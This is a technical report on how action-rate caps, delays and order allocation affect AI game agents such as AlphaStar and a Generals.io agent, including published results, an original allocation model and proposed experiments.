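That month, Faker discussed the match on South Korean television with Lee Sedol, the former Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. According to 楊's report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, *Faker有望對決馬斯克AI！「人類直覺」會是重要武器*, Lee thought people would struggle against an AI system unless it had some limits. Faker said that if a program could react instantly, a person would hardly ever land a skill on it. He wanted both sides to have the same reaction conditions, so that the match would test judgement and control. He also said it was not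 yet clear when the technology would be ready.

The match had not taken place by 10 November 2026 because Grok 5 wasn't finished yet. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk was then still preparing Grok 4.8 for a limited release. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake a leading rival within two or three months, which points to early 2027.

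The announced limits would rule out a direct connection to the game but still allow several advantages. People have 20/20 vision only in the small area they are looking at directly, while a camera can show the whole monitor equally sharply. Grok could read the minimap, the health bars and the main fight at once, but a person has to glance from one to the other. The limit on click rate doesn't specify whether it applies to an average or to short bursts, and neither limit covers how accurately Grok may click. The limits also leave open whether the five characters would have separate players or one program that sees all five screens.

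## Capping the number of orders per second

Rules on targets, selections and the camera slow a program down only if each action takes time or uses up part of a limited supply. A *rate cap* creates such a supply by allowing at most a fixed number of actions in a given period. The number of orders an agent can give under the cap is its *order budget*. The length of the period matters as much as the number of actions, because a program allowed 264 actions a minute could spread them evenly, at one every 0.23 seconds, or use them all in the first twelve seconds and then do nothing.

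### Refusing the 23rd action

The October 2019 version of AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The monitoring layer can enforce such a cap in four steps:

1. Keep a list of the times at which the agent's recent actions went through.
2. When the agent submits a new action, delete every time that is more than five seconds old.
3. If the new action only repeats the previous one, let it through without adding it to the list.
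4. Otherwise, count the times on the list. If there are fewer than 22, let the action through and add its time. If there are already 22, refuse it.

The window slides, so it always covers the last five seconds. If the layer instead reset the count every five seconds, an agent could take 22 actions just before a reset and 22 just after, or 44 within two seconds.

But even a sliding window doesn't force the agent to space out its actions. An agent that acts in every game step uses up its 22 allowed actions in about one second. The layer then blocks every action for roughly four seconds, until the first one is five seconds old. After that, old actions leave the window as fast as the agent made them, so it can send another burst.

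In the December 2018 version, the layer dropped any action over the limit. An agent that reached the limit with trivial orders could therefore lose an urgent one, which gave it a reason to save actions for a fight.

The exemption for duplicates covers habits that AlphaStar picked up from people, such as ordering the same soldiers to the same spot several times. According to Mathieu and colleagues, the repeat field lets an agent issue some actions up to four times in one game step, much as a person does by pressing a key rapidly. These repeats don't help the agent split its army, but they can help with production, where each repeat may create another soldier.

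### A minimum gap or several windows

A minimum gap between actions is simpler than a cap. The test agents that Vinyals and colleagues used in 2017 had a gap of eight game steps, which allows 14 actions in five seconds. A gap of five steps, or about 0.23 seconds, would allow 22 actions in five seconds, the same as AlphaStar's cap. However, an agent with a minimum gap can't save up actions, so even after a quiet minute it has to wait 0.23 seconds between orders.

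DeepMind gave the December 2018 version four caps, with values taken from human statistics:

| Period | Highest rate per minute | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The agent had to obey all four limits at once. It could take 50 actions in five seconds and another 50 in the next five, but then had to stop for five seconds because it had reached the limit of 100 actions in fifteen seconds. The longer windows kept its average rate down while still allowing short bursts.

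The next table shows, for each rule, the most actions an agent could take from the start of a battle if the agent has been idle for a minute and then tries to act in every game step.

| Rule | First second | First 5 seconds | First 10 seconds | First minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action every 0.23 seconds | 4 | 22 | 44 | 264 |
| At most 22 in any 5 seconds | 22 | 22 | 44 | 264 |
| The four caps of December 2018 | 22 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
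| At most 264 in any minute | 22 | 112 | 224 | 264 |

In the first second, only the minimum gap has any effect. All three kinds of cap let the agent give 22 different orders.

The totals allowed by the 2018 and 2019 caps differ by only 14% over a whole minute, but in a ten-second battle the 2018 caps allowed 100 actions and the 2019 cap allowed 44. This helps explain how the 2018 version could have a modest average action rate and still be much faster than MaNa in the decisive fights.

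The 2019 version also capped orders over longer windows. In *I spoke to Google about their AI*, on the games website Rock Paper Shotgun, Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, said these caps kept the average rate reasonable. He didn't give their values, so the true maximum for a minute may have been below 264.

A cap can also be combined with a minimum gap between actions. If an agent were limited to 22 actions in five seconds, with at least two game steps between them, a burst of 22 would take two seconds instead of one. A longer gap would slow the burst further, but it would also stop the agent from doing things that people do quickly, such as pressing three production keys in a row.

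### Converting the cap into APM

Twenty-two *agent actions* in five seconds are 264 a minute. StarCraft II's own counter would show a much higher number for the same play, so the rate is not as slow for a professional as it sounds.

According to DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, one agent action combines a selection, an ability such as "move", and a target, and can add three to the game's APM counter. The cap of 264 agent actions per minute therefore allows at most 264 × 3 = 792 APM.

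An order with a target adds three actions to the game's count. Selecting a base and ordering a worker adds two, because the order has no target, and a camera move adds none. If an agent makes 3 camera moves and gives 12 orders with targets and 7 without in five seconds, the game counts 0 + 36 + 14 = 50 actions, a rate of 600 actions per minute (APM).

A person needs at least three physical inputs to do what the agent does in one action: drag a box, press a key and click on the target. To match 22 such actions in five seconds, they would have to make at least 66 inputs, or about 13 a second, without a mistake.

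The 2018 caps also counted agent actions, so the game's counter could show well over 600 APM while AlphaStar stayed within its limit of 600. This confused many viewers.

### How fast AlphaStar played on the public server

792 is only an upper limit. Vinyals and colleagues published the rates that the final 2019 agents and human players reached in games on Battle.net, Blizzard's official server. The 99.9% columns give the rate that each exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

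| Race and measure | AlphaStar average | AlphaStar 99.9% | AlphaStar maximum | Human average | Human 99.9% | Human maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, APM | 200 | 554 | 755 | 260 | 789 | 890 |
| Terran, effective APM | 183 | 487 | 571 | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss, APM | 205 | 537 | 621 | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Protoss, effective APM | 187 | 503 | 587 | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg, APM | 259 | 823 | 1,192 | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |
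| Zerg, effective APM | 211 | 655 | 823 | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute (APM) than human players with every race, but its effective APM was slightly higher. Between 81% and 92% of its actions counted as effective, compared with 65% to 71% of human players' actions.

AlphaStar's peaks were lower than the human players' on both measures. However, nobody reaches 4,199 APM by giving separate orders. The highest human figures, which belong to Zerg players, almost certainly come from holding down a key, as Serral did with his larvae. The professionals Korzekwa studied mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, well below AlphaStar's 99.9% figures. The published rates don't separate combat from the rest of the game, so we can't tell from them how often AlphaStar exceeded human speed in a fight.

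AlphaStar's maximum APM as Zerg was 1,192, above the ceiling of 792, probably because the cap ignores duplicate actions. Its effective APM also exceeded the ceiling, reaching 823, which suggests that some of the exempt duplicates were useful.

### Ladder results

The final agents played 90 games on Battle.net's European ladder, 30 with each race. They used anonymous accounts, and their opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment without knowing which games would be against AlphaStar.

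| Race | Wins in 30 games | Match Making Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

On average, these ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of the server's roughly 90,000 ranked players. The Protoss agent's rating was close to TLO's average of 6,336.

The permitted speed can't by itself explain AlphaStar's strength. An agent that had only learned to imitate people had an average rating of 3,699 on the same ladder, better than 84% of players but far below the final agents. Vinyals and colleagues also had the imitation agent play against itself under various caps and found that the limit they chose didn't hurt the performance of this agent, which played at a human pace. Most of the improvement came from further training. The ladder results don't show whether that training taught AlphaStar better strategy, more valuable use of each action in combat,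 or both.

The results also don't show whether players could learn to exploit AlphaStar by studying it over many games, because the agent played anonymously. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they chose anonymous play partly to keep conditions stable. MaNa said he could still see some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

### Looser caps made the agent weaker

To test the cap's effect on strength, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under seven settings and rated them on an *Elo* scale. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. An agent that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's built-in Elite opponent has a rating of 603.

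| Cap, compared with AlphaStar's | Agent actions in 5 seconds | Highest possible APM | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 79 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 198 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 396 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 792 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,584 | 1,411 |
| No cap | No limit | No limit | 1,392 |

Very tight caps clearly hurt performance. But an agent limited to about two actions every five seconds was still rated far above Elite, so most of the skills needed to beat Elite require little speed.

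Halving AlphaStar's cap lowered its performance by only four points, a negligible drop. Its highest possible rate would then have been 396 APM, close to what professionals manage in combat. If the result also holds for fully trained agents, DeepMind might have answered much of the criticism of AlphaStar's speed with little loss of performance.

Surprisingly, loosening the cap also lowered the agent's rating. Removing it entirely reduced the rating by 148 points, and under the paper's rating model, the higher-rated agent wins roughly six in ten games at that gap. The agent with no cap was rated slightly below the one capped at a quarter of AlphaStar's limit.

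An agent that may act faster can always choose not to, so the best possible play can't get worse when the cap loosens. The problem must lie in what the agents learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed more actions may have spent more of its training refining its micro and less learning diverse strategies. For example, if an agent learns early in training that it can win most fights by controlling Stalkers individually, it gets little reward for trying anything else, and may then lose to an opponent that Stalkers can't beat.

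TLO's experience fits this explanation. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that the agents' style before the restrictions was "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack. He noticed more varied strategies soon after DeepMind introduced the limits. MaNa similarly thought the 2018 agents were so focused on winning with basic soldiers that they hardly built anything more advanced.

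The amount of training could be another explanation. Each agent in the test trained for 10 billion steps. If each step is one action, an agent that acts twice as often plays half as many games. It would play 5 million games at 2,000 actions per game, but 2.5 million at 4,000. The agents with looser caps might have caught up with more training.

The training was short. The full system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, so 10 billion steps would take a little over two days, while the final agents trained for 44 days. The test used only one map and Protoss against Protoss games, and it left out the opponents that full training uses to find an agent's weaknesses. These opponents might have forced the faster agents to find more varied strategies.

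The researchers played 11,000 games to estimate each rating, so luck in individual games is unlikely to explain a gap of 148 points. But those games can't show how much two agents trained under the same cap would differ. Repeating the training several times at each setting would show whether the drop is reliable.

### Equal numbers of unequal actions

A cap limits how many actions an agent takes but not how much each one achieves. Total human actions per minute (APM) includes empty actions, such as MaNa's switching between control groups, so a cap based on it lets a program take more useful actions than a person does.

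Older programs had already shown that the rate of orders alone can mean little. Gamasutra's *APM is not everything in StarCraft* describes *Brood War* matches between two programs, EISBot and the much faster Overmind. EISBot could win with far fewer actions because it tried to act only when necessary, such as by ordering a badly hurt soldier to flee. Many of Overmind's orders may have had no effect on the outcome. But the article also points out that every StarCraft strategy has a counter, so EISBot's wins don't prove that its individual orders were better.

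In the opening scene, a full response to the two attacks takes at most 17 actions, including two camera moves. AlphaStar could perform all of them in less than a second and still have five actions left under its cap. In five seconds, a person at 300 APM could individually pull back eight of the twelve hurt soldiers, but would have no time to respond to the landing at the base. If AlphaStar's cap were halved, the agent would have only 11 actions and would have to choose which soldiers to save.

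Developers can base the cap on how fast people act in combat, after removing repeated and empty actions from the count. This is more practical than weighting each action by its worth, because the same order can be useless in one moment and decisive in the next. Developers don't need to find the exact human limit. If they set the cap clearly below it, a win is better evidence of good decisions, although the program may still benefit from its precision.

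In a statement published with the paper, TLO wrote that playing against the agent under the 2019 limits felt "very fair" and very different from playing against the 2018 version. He thought the agent was better than people in some ways and worse in others, and didn't think its control went beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that it controlled some units well and others badly, and sometimes blew up its own soldiers.

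His opinion is useful because he played against both versions and knows what professionals can do. But he had advised DeepMind on the limits, so he wasn't an independent judge. What a person could theoretically achieve is also a generous standard, because a person can perform any one of 22 precise orders but not all 22 within a second.

### Replacing the cap with a delay

One proposal in the online debate about AlphaStar was to drop the other limits and delay everything the agent does by 400 to 500 milliseconds. Its supporter argued that extreme speed and accuracy help little when every order arrives late. The agent would have to predict what was about to happen, which should push it towards longer-term planning. Developers would also need to set only one number, instead of separate limits for speed, precision and the camera.

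A delay weakens quick reactions. Suppose a soldier under fire loses 40 health points a second. Without a delay, the agent can wait until the soldier has only a few points left before pulling it back. With a half-second delay, the soldier loses another 20 points before it starts to move, so the agent has to give the order while the soldier still has more than 20. The soldier then spends less time shooting. If the enemy switches to another target in that half second, the agent has withdrawn the soldier unnecessarily.

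But a delay hardly limits breadth, because the agent can do this for every soldier on every front at once. The table shows when the last order takes effect if 20 soldiers on each front need separate orders. The times exclude camera moves, and the first two rows use a half-second delay.

| Rule | 1 front | 2 fronts | 3 fronts | 5 fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, with all orders in one list | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
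| Delay, with one order per game step | 1.4 s | 2.3 s | 3.2 s | 5.0 s |
| At most 22 orders in any 5 seconds | 0.9 s | 5.8 s | 10.7 s | 20.5 s |
| One order every 0.23 seconds | 4.5 s | 9.1 s | 13.6 s | 22.7 s |

If the agent can send a list of orders, the number of fronts makes no difference. Even with one order per game step, it finishes three fronts in about three seconds, while a person at 300 APM would need 36 seconds. On a single front, the cap is more lenient than the delay with one order per step, because all 20 orders fit into one burst. The cap starts to matter on the second front, where the agent runs out of actions and has to decide which soldiers can wait.

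The December 2018 version of AlphaStar provides some evidence that an agent can control several fronts despite a delay. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement gives its average delay as 350 milliseconds, not far below the proposed 400 to 500, and the agent still managed separate groups of Stalkers around MaNa's army. But about 250 of those milliseconds were a wait before the next observation, and AlphaStar chose its length. It could shorten that wait in a fight, so its games don't test a fixed delay in the proposed range.

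A delay would enforce serial control if the agent also had to wait for each order to take effect before sending the next, because the delay would then set a minimum gap between orders. With a half-second delay, the agent could give ten orders in five seconds across all its fronts, slightly less than half the number allowed by AlphaStar's cap.

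## What ideal allocation achieves under a cap

Under a cap, an agent attacked in two places may have more useful orders to give than it can send. Its *allocation* is its choice of which units and fronts receive the available orders. Human players face the same shortage, so an agent limited to as many orders as a human can give could still beat them on several fronts by sending each order where it matters most.

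A simple model illustrates how large this advantage could be. The model is original to this report, not a published result, and its numbers are calculated, not measured in games.

### The best 20 orders out of 100

Suppose an agent could usefully give N different orders but has time for only K of them. Each order has a value, such as the amount of health it would save. The values are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so about 63% of orders are worth less than 1 and only 5% are worth more than 3. In the opening scene, pulling back a soldier who is about to die would be one of the rare valuable orders.

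An agent that knows every value and gives the K best orders gains, on average,

total value = K × (1 + H_N − H_K)

H_N is the *harmonic number* 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. The formula follows from a special property of the exponential distribution. If an order is worth more than some amount, its value exceeds that amount by 1 on average, however large the amount is. The derivation rejects the worst orders one at a time:

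1. The chance that one order is worth more than x is e^(−x), so the chance that all N are is e^(−Nx). The least valuable order is therefore worth 1/N on average.
2. The other N − 1 values exceed this one by amounts that again follow the original distribution. The second-lowest value is therefore higher by 1/(N − 1) on average, the third-lowest by another 1/(N − 2), and so on.
3. After N − K rejections, the last rejected order is worth 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(K + 1) on average, which equals H_N − H_K.
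4. Each of the K remaining orders exceeds that value by 1 on average, so it is worth 1 + H_N − H_K. Multiplying by K gives the total.

The table applies the formula to 100 possible orders and compares the result with choosing at random.

| Orders given | Value of the best orders | Value of random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 51.8 | 20 |
| 40 | 76.4 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

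The 20 best orders are worth more than two and a half times as much as 20 random ones. Even the ten best are worth 63% more than 20 random ones.

When the cap is halved from 20 orders to ten, the ideal agent loses only 37% of its value, while a player who chooses at random loses half. The agent loses less because it gives up its less valuable orders first. Its ten best orders are worth about 3.3 each, and the next ten about 1.9. Developers would have to cut the cap to about five orders to bring the agent down to the value of 20 random ones.

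In the test by Vinyals and colleagues, halving AlphaStar's action cap lowered the agent's rating by only four points. This could mean that the best orders are worth much more than the rest, but the agent may also have had few uses for the extra actions.

### How unequal the orders are

Good allocation helps only if some orders are worth more than others. If all 100 orders are worth 1, any 20 of them are worth 20 in total, and halving the cap halves the result. The next table adds a case in between, where values are spread evenly from 0 to 2. The average value is 1 in all three rows.

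| Values of the 100 orders | 20 random orders | 20 best | 10 best | Loss from halving the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 20 | 35.8 | 18.9 | 47% |
| Exponential | 20 | 51.8 | 32.6 | 37% |

StarCraft has situations of both kinds. When a tight group of identical, healthy soldiers has to scatter before a shell that could land anywhere among them, one order is about as good as another, and only giving orders faster helps. A few orders provide most of the benefit when a few soldiers in a large crowd are close to death.

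The advantage also grows with the number of fronts, because more fronts offer more orders to choose from. If each front offers 50 possible orders and the agent can give 20 in total, the best 20 are worth 38.0 on one front, 51.8 on two and 65.6 on four. A player who chooses at random gets a value of 20 in each case. But the ideal agent captures a smaller share of the available value as fronts are added, falling from 76% on one front to 33% on four, so fighting in many places can still be a bad idea for it.

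A more realistic assumption than random choice is that professionals judge well the orders they notice but miss some. Suppose a professional notices a random half of the 100 possible orders and gives the best 20 of those. These are worth 38.0, compared with 51.8 for an agent that gives the best 20 of all 100. The agent could match the professional with 13 orders, but if its cap were halved to ten, it would get only 32.6 and fall behind.

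### The cost of changing fronts

People also lose time when they switch fronts. Suppose there are four fronts with 25 possible orders each, and a player has time for 20 orders. The player starts at one front, and each move to another takes as long as four orders, or one second if an order takes a quarter of a second. The player chooses which fronts to visit without knowing what they need, visits each chosen front once, and gives the best orders available across the fronts visited.

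| Fronts visited | Changes are free | Each change costs one order | Each change costs four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| 2 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 46.1 | 43.3 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 46.7 | 27.8 |

A player who loses four orders with each change of front does best with two fronts. A third front gives the player more orders to choose from, but switching to it loses about as much value as it adds. A player who loses no orders when switching gains from every additional front and ends up with 53% more value than the first player. Both players choose equally well, so the whole gap comes from the penalty for changing fronts.

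The column in which a switch uses one order resembles AlphaStar's October 2019 camera rule, under which a camera move used one of the agent's 22 actions. In the model, the agent then loses only 10% of its value at four fronts. If a person loses anywhere near four orders per switch, a camera rule that uses one action limits the agent much less than switching limits a person.

The model covers a single round of visits. In a longer battle the player has to return to each front, so the penalty recurs.

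### Saving orders for the decisive seconds

An agent can also choose when to issue its orders. Suppose a 30-second stretch contains one five-second battle and is otherwise quiet. Each five-second period offers 100 possible orders, with an average value of 1 during the battle and 0.1 in quiet periods. The table compares three caps that each allow 60 orders over the whole stretch.

| Cap | Orders in the battle | Orders in each quiet period | Total value |
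|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in each five seconds | 10 | 10 | 48.9 |
| 20 in each five seconds and 60 in 30 seconds | 20 | 8 | 65.7 |
| 60 in 30 seconds | 60 | 0 | 90.5 |

Each agent averages 120 orders a minute, but the agent with the loosest cap gets almost twice as much value from its orders as the agent with the tightest. It has no reason to save orders for the quiet periods, because the sixtieth-best order in the battle is worth about 0.52, the same as the best order in a quiet period.

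Saving orders for a battle has diminishing returns. The agent with the loosest cap gives six times as many orders in the battle as the one with the tightest, but those orders are worth only 2.8 times as much in total. An agent also has to know that the battle is coming, because if it saves orders for an attack that never happens, it neglects its economy without gaining anything.

Korzekwa noticed that the December 2018 version of AlphaStar saved actions for fights. People can't do this to the same extent, because slowing down for half a minute doesn't let them move their hands six times as fast afterwards.

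### Restless bandits

The model treats each order's value as fixed, but in a real game it changes while the player attends to something else. A soldier who could wait a second ago may now be about to die. Mathematicians call problems of this kind *restless bandits*. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the research on them.

In the older, non-restless version, a person has several projects and can work on one at a time, while the others stay as they are. Gittins and Jones showed that this problem has a simple solution if later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones. The person calculates an index for each project from that project's prospects alone, and always works on the project with the highest index.

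In the late 1980s Peter Whittle let the neglected projects change as well, and allowed the person to work on M projects at a time. In StarCraft, the projects are squads, and M is the number that can receive an order in each period. Whittle started from an easier problem in which the player must only average M orders per period, which resembles a cap over a very long window. The best result in this easier problem is an upper limit on what a player who must give exactly M orders every period can achieve. The easier problem also splits into a separate problem for each squad, linked only by a common penalty for each order.

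That price leads to the *Whittle index*. Suppose the player receives a fixed payment, which Niño-Mora calls a "subsidy for passivity", for every second in which a squad gets no order. The squad's index is the payment at which giving it an order and leaving it alone are equally good. For example, suppose an order would save soldiers worth 6 points and there will be no second chance to give it. The player should give the order if the payment is below 6 and leave the squad alone if it is above 6, so the index is 6.

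The index includes later effects, so an order that gains one point a second for the ten seconds left in a battle has an index of 10, not 1. The index makes sense only if raising the reward for leaving a squad alone never turns a situation where that is the best choice into one where the squad needs an order. This condition, called *indexability*, can be hard to prove.

Under Whittle's rule, the player gives orders to the M squads with the highest indices. This is not always the best choice. Suppose a battle lasts two seconds and the player can give one order per second. An order to squad A saves 5 points now or 4.5 a second later. An order to squad B saves 3 points now and nothing later. The indices are 5 and 3, so a player who follows the rule helps A first and saves 5 points in total. Helping B first would save 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 points.

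Finding the best sequence is much harder. Niño-Mora reports that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the general problem to be *PSPACE-hard*, even when nothing in it is random. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. Whittle conjectured that his rule comes close to the best average result when there are many projects of a few types and the share that receives attention stays fixed.

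A short fight differs from this setting because it ends soon and many soldiers need only one order. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) develops an index for problems with a fixed end in which each project can receive the resource only once. The paper proves that the gap between the index's performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The index does not require proving indexability.

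Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, tested Whittle's rule on a problem similar to commanding squads. They simulated a few human operators looking after a fleet of delivery robots. Each robot travelled through seven waypoints and could get stuck and need an operator to free it. With up to four robots and two operators, the researchers could calculate the best possible policy, and the cost under Whittle's rule was at most 1.13 times the optimum. The gap widened as the number of robots per operator grew.

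In fleets too large for an exact solution, Whittle's rule had lower costs than the simpler rules it was compared with. The worst was a reactive policy that sent operators only to robots that were already stuck, choosing at random when there were more stuck robots than operators. A player who only rushes from one emergency to the next behaves in roughly this way.

Whittle's rule was also fast. With nine robots and three operators, it chose which robots to help in less than two microseconds, because the computer had calculated the indices in advance. A method that looked two steps ahead took about a minute. A game step in StarCraft II lasts far longer than two microseconds, so a program could rank its squads this way at every step if it had good estimates of their indices.

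Getting those estimates is the difficult part. Dahiya and colleagues gave their program the exact chances of success and failure for each robot. They also assumed that the robots did not affect each other, whereas pulling one soldier back from a fight leaves the next more exposed. An opponent could also exploit a fixed rule by staging a small attack that looks urgent and then striking elsewhere.

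### Advising people on where to act

If people lose value through poor allocation, advice about where to act should help them even if they can't act any faster. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, tested this with more than 150 operators managing teams of simulated and physical robots in search-and-rescue and warehouse tasks. A program suggested one action at a time, and the operators could ignore its suggestions.

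For each possible action, the program estimated how long the operator would take and what the team would gain. It looked only a fixed number of actions ahead, because searching every possibility would have taken far too long. The advice significantly improved the teams' performance in both tasks. In the warehouse, advice based on deeper planning could outperform simpler advice, but operators with a technical background followed the simpler advice more often.

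Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe an earlier search-and-rescue experiment in which people with six robots did no better than people with three, and some did significantly worse. These operators gave too little attention to the most urgent tasks. Extra robots add possible orders, as extra fronts do in the model, but they only help a player who can find the valuable orders.

The operators in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study were not experts, so professional StarCraft players would probably gain less from such advice. The advice also both pointed out problems that the operators might not have noticed and ranked them, so the improvement doesn't show how much people lose by ranking problems badly and how much by missing them.

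### Generals.io: the same order rate for everyone

StarCraft is a poor test of allocation because programs and people give orders at different speeds. In Generals.io, a browser-based strategy game, everyone has the same limit. The game advances every half second, and each time a player can move one stack of soldiers to a neighbouring square. That allows at most ten orders in five seconds, less than half of AlphaStar's limit of 22.

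The map is a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, about a fifth of which are impassable mountains. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Players see only their own squares and adjacent squares, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and soldiers. Generals and captured castles each produce one soldier every two ticks, and each ordinary square a player owns produces one every 50 ticks.

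Fighting on several fronts takes more orders in Generals.io than in StarCraft, because a stack needs a new order for every square, while a StarCraft squad keeps walking after a single order. An attack across 20 squares takes ten seconds and uses every order the player has in that time. If the player makes four moves elsewhere during the attack, it arrives two seconds later.

The orders also differ greatly in value. Taking an enemy square one tick before the whole territory produces soldiers gives the player one extra soldier and the opponent one fewer. A delay of one tick postpones that effect until the next round of production, 25 seconds away. So this game seems to meet the conditions under which the model predicts a large benefit from good allocation.

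### From the top 25 to first place

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent for the two-player version of the game. They began with 347,000 recorded games and kept 16,320 in which at least one player had a high rating. The agent first learned to predict the human players' moves, which took three hours on one graphics processor. It then trained for 36 hours against its three most recent versions. Whenever a new version did well enough against them, it replaced the oldest.

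The agent played 4,700 games against people and ranked among the top 25 players, or the top 0.003% of the leaderboard. It won about 10% of its games against the five best players. It therefore could not reliably beat the best people, even with an equal order rate, a view of every visible square and instant calculation.

One of the training experiments shows how much the distribution of orders can matter. An agent rewarded only for winning spent most of its time gathering soldiers and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The researchers then added small rewards for gaining land, soldiers and castles. The new agent divided its effort more evenly and won 71.9% of its games against the earlier one, although both could make the same number of moves. The extra rewards may also have improved the individual moves, so the result can't be credited to allocation alone.

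A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presented a much stronger agent. It learned without human games or the extra rewards, by playing against its current self for seven days on four graphics processors. The researchers first placed the two generals only a few squares apart, because an agent that moves at random would hardly ever find a distant one, and increased the distance as the agent improved.

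From April to June 2026, this agent played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder and won 82.5% of them. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings in that period.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human players | 877 | 192 | 82.0% |
| Human players rated 100 or higher | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu were the two highest-rated human players. Their rows include 15 games played after the two months, three in June and twelve in September 2026. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, played the agent 256 times and so had many chances to find a weakness. AlphaStar's opponents had no such opportunity in its 90 anonymous ladder games.

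An agent can therefore beat the best human players even when it is allowed no more orders than they are. In 2025, the earlier agent usually lost to the best players under the same cap, so the improvement came from better use of the available moves.

The agent may still have made somewhat more moves than its opponents, because players don't use every tick. To check their simulator, Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games with about 3.88 million ticks. With two players per game, there were 7.77 million chances to move, and players used 6.31 million of them, or 81%. An agent that moved in every tick would make at most 23% more moves than this average. The difference against top players is probably smaller, because the average includes weaker players and some of the unused ticks fall at the start of the game, when nobody has soldiers to move.

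### Allocation, perception or planning

In the model, choosing the best orders is trivial once the agent knows what each is worth. A real player first has to notice that an order is possible, which takes perception, and then estimate its effects, which takes planning. Allocation in the narrow sense is only the last step, comparing orders on different fronts. The agent could be better than people at any of these three steps.

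The newer agent has clear advantages in perception. Every tick, it receives all the squares it can currently see, along with a perfect record of how many enemy soldiers it last saw on each square and how long ago. The 2025 agent lacked this record, so better memory may explain part of the improvement. The newer agent also receives the opponent's land and soldier totals for the last 512 ticks, which no person could remember exactly.

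Straka and Schmid connected the complete view with good allocation. Unlike most players, their agent occasionally made moves far from the main action to prepare stacks for later use. But a complete view didn't guarantee good decisions. In one game the agent kept capturing castles while the opponent was attacking it, even though its input included the attack.

The agent also acts on newer information than human players do. It needs about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, so it can respond to each new position within the same tick. Human players often queue several moves. If a player queues five and doesn't change them, the last one is based on information more than two seconds old. Queued moves also make it harder to turn to another front, because the player has to interrupt a planned path and find the other stack.

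There is also evidence of planning or inference. Straka and colleagues examined one part of the agent's network that seemed to track where the enemy general might be. They divided the map into 64 blocks. When the agent had met the enemy but not yet seen the general, this part focused on the correct block 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The agent therefore seems to infer where a decisive attack should go, though the researchers note that this doesn't prove the network uses the information to choose its moves.

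Capturing a castle also requires planning. It uses up 40 to 50 soldiers, and the castle produces one soldier every two ticks, so replacing them takes 80 to 100 ticks, or 40 to 50 seconds. To judge how much the order to capture it is worth, a player has to predict whether the opponent will attack within that time.

Human.exe, a rival program that uses hand-written rules, tries about thirty plans in a fixed order of priority and carries out the first that applies. To expand its territory, it calculates which combination of paths makes the best use of a limited number of moves. This allocation method is much like the model's, but Human.exe lost all 13 of its rated games against the 2026 agent. Calculating the best combination helps little if the program misjudges what each path is worth or follows the wrong plan.

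### An experiment to separate the causes

The simplest test would be to slow the game down. If each tick lasted five seconds instead of half a second, people would have the same information and the same number of moves, but ten times as long to look around and compare fronts. If they then won as often as the agent, its advantage at normal speed would come from people's limited time and attention. If the agent still won about three quarters of its games against the best player, better planning or memory would be the likelier cause. The existing agent could play this version without new training.

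A second experiment could split each decision into two parts, choosing an area of the map and choosing a move there, and assign each part to either a person or the agent. The software could highlight the area on the screen when the agent chooses it, and limit the agent to the squares around the mouse pointer when the person does. All four combinations would play the same opponents at the same order rate. The win rates in this table are invented to show how researchers could read the results.

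| Who chooses the area | Who chooses the move | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 30% |
| Agent | Person | 55% |
| Person | Agent | 45% |
| Agent | Agent | 74% |

With these numbers, letting the agent choose the area would add 25 percentage points and letting it choose the move would add 15. The remaining four points would come from combining the two choices, for example because the agent picks areas where it can make a good move.

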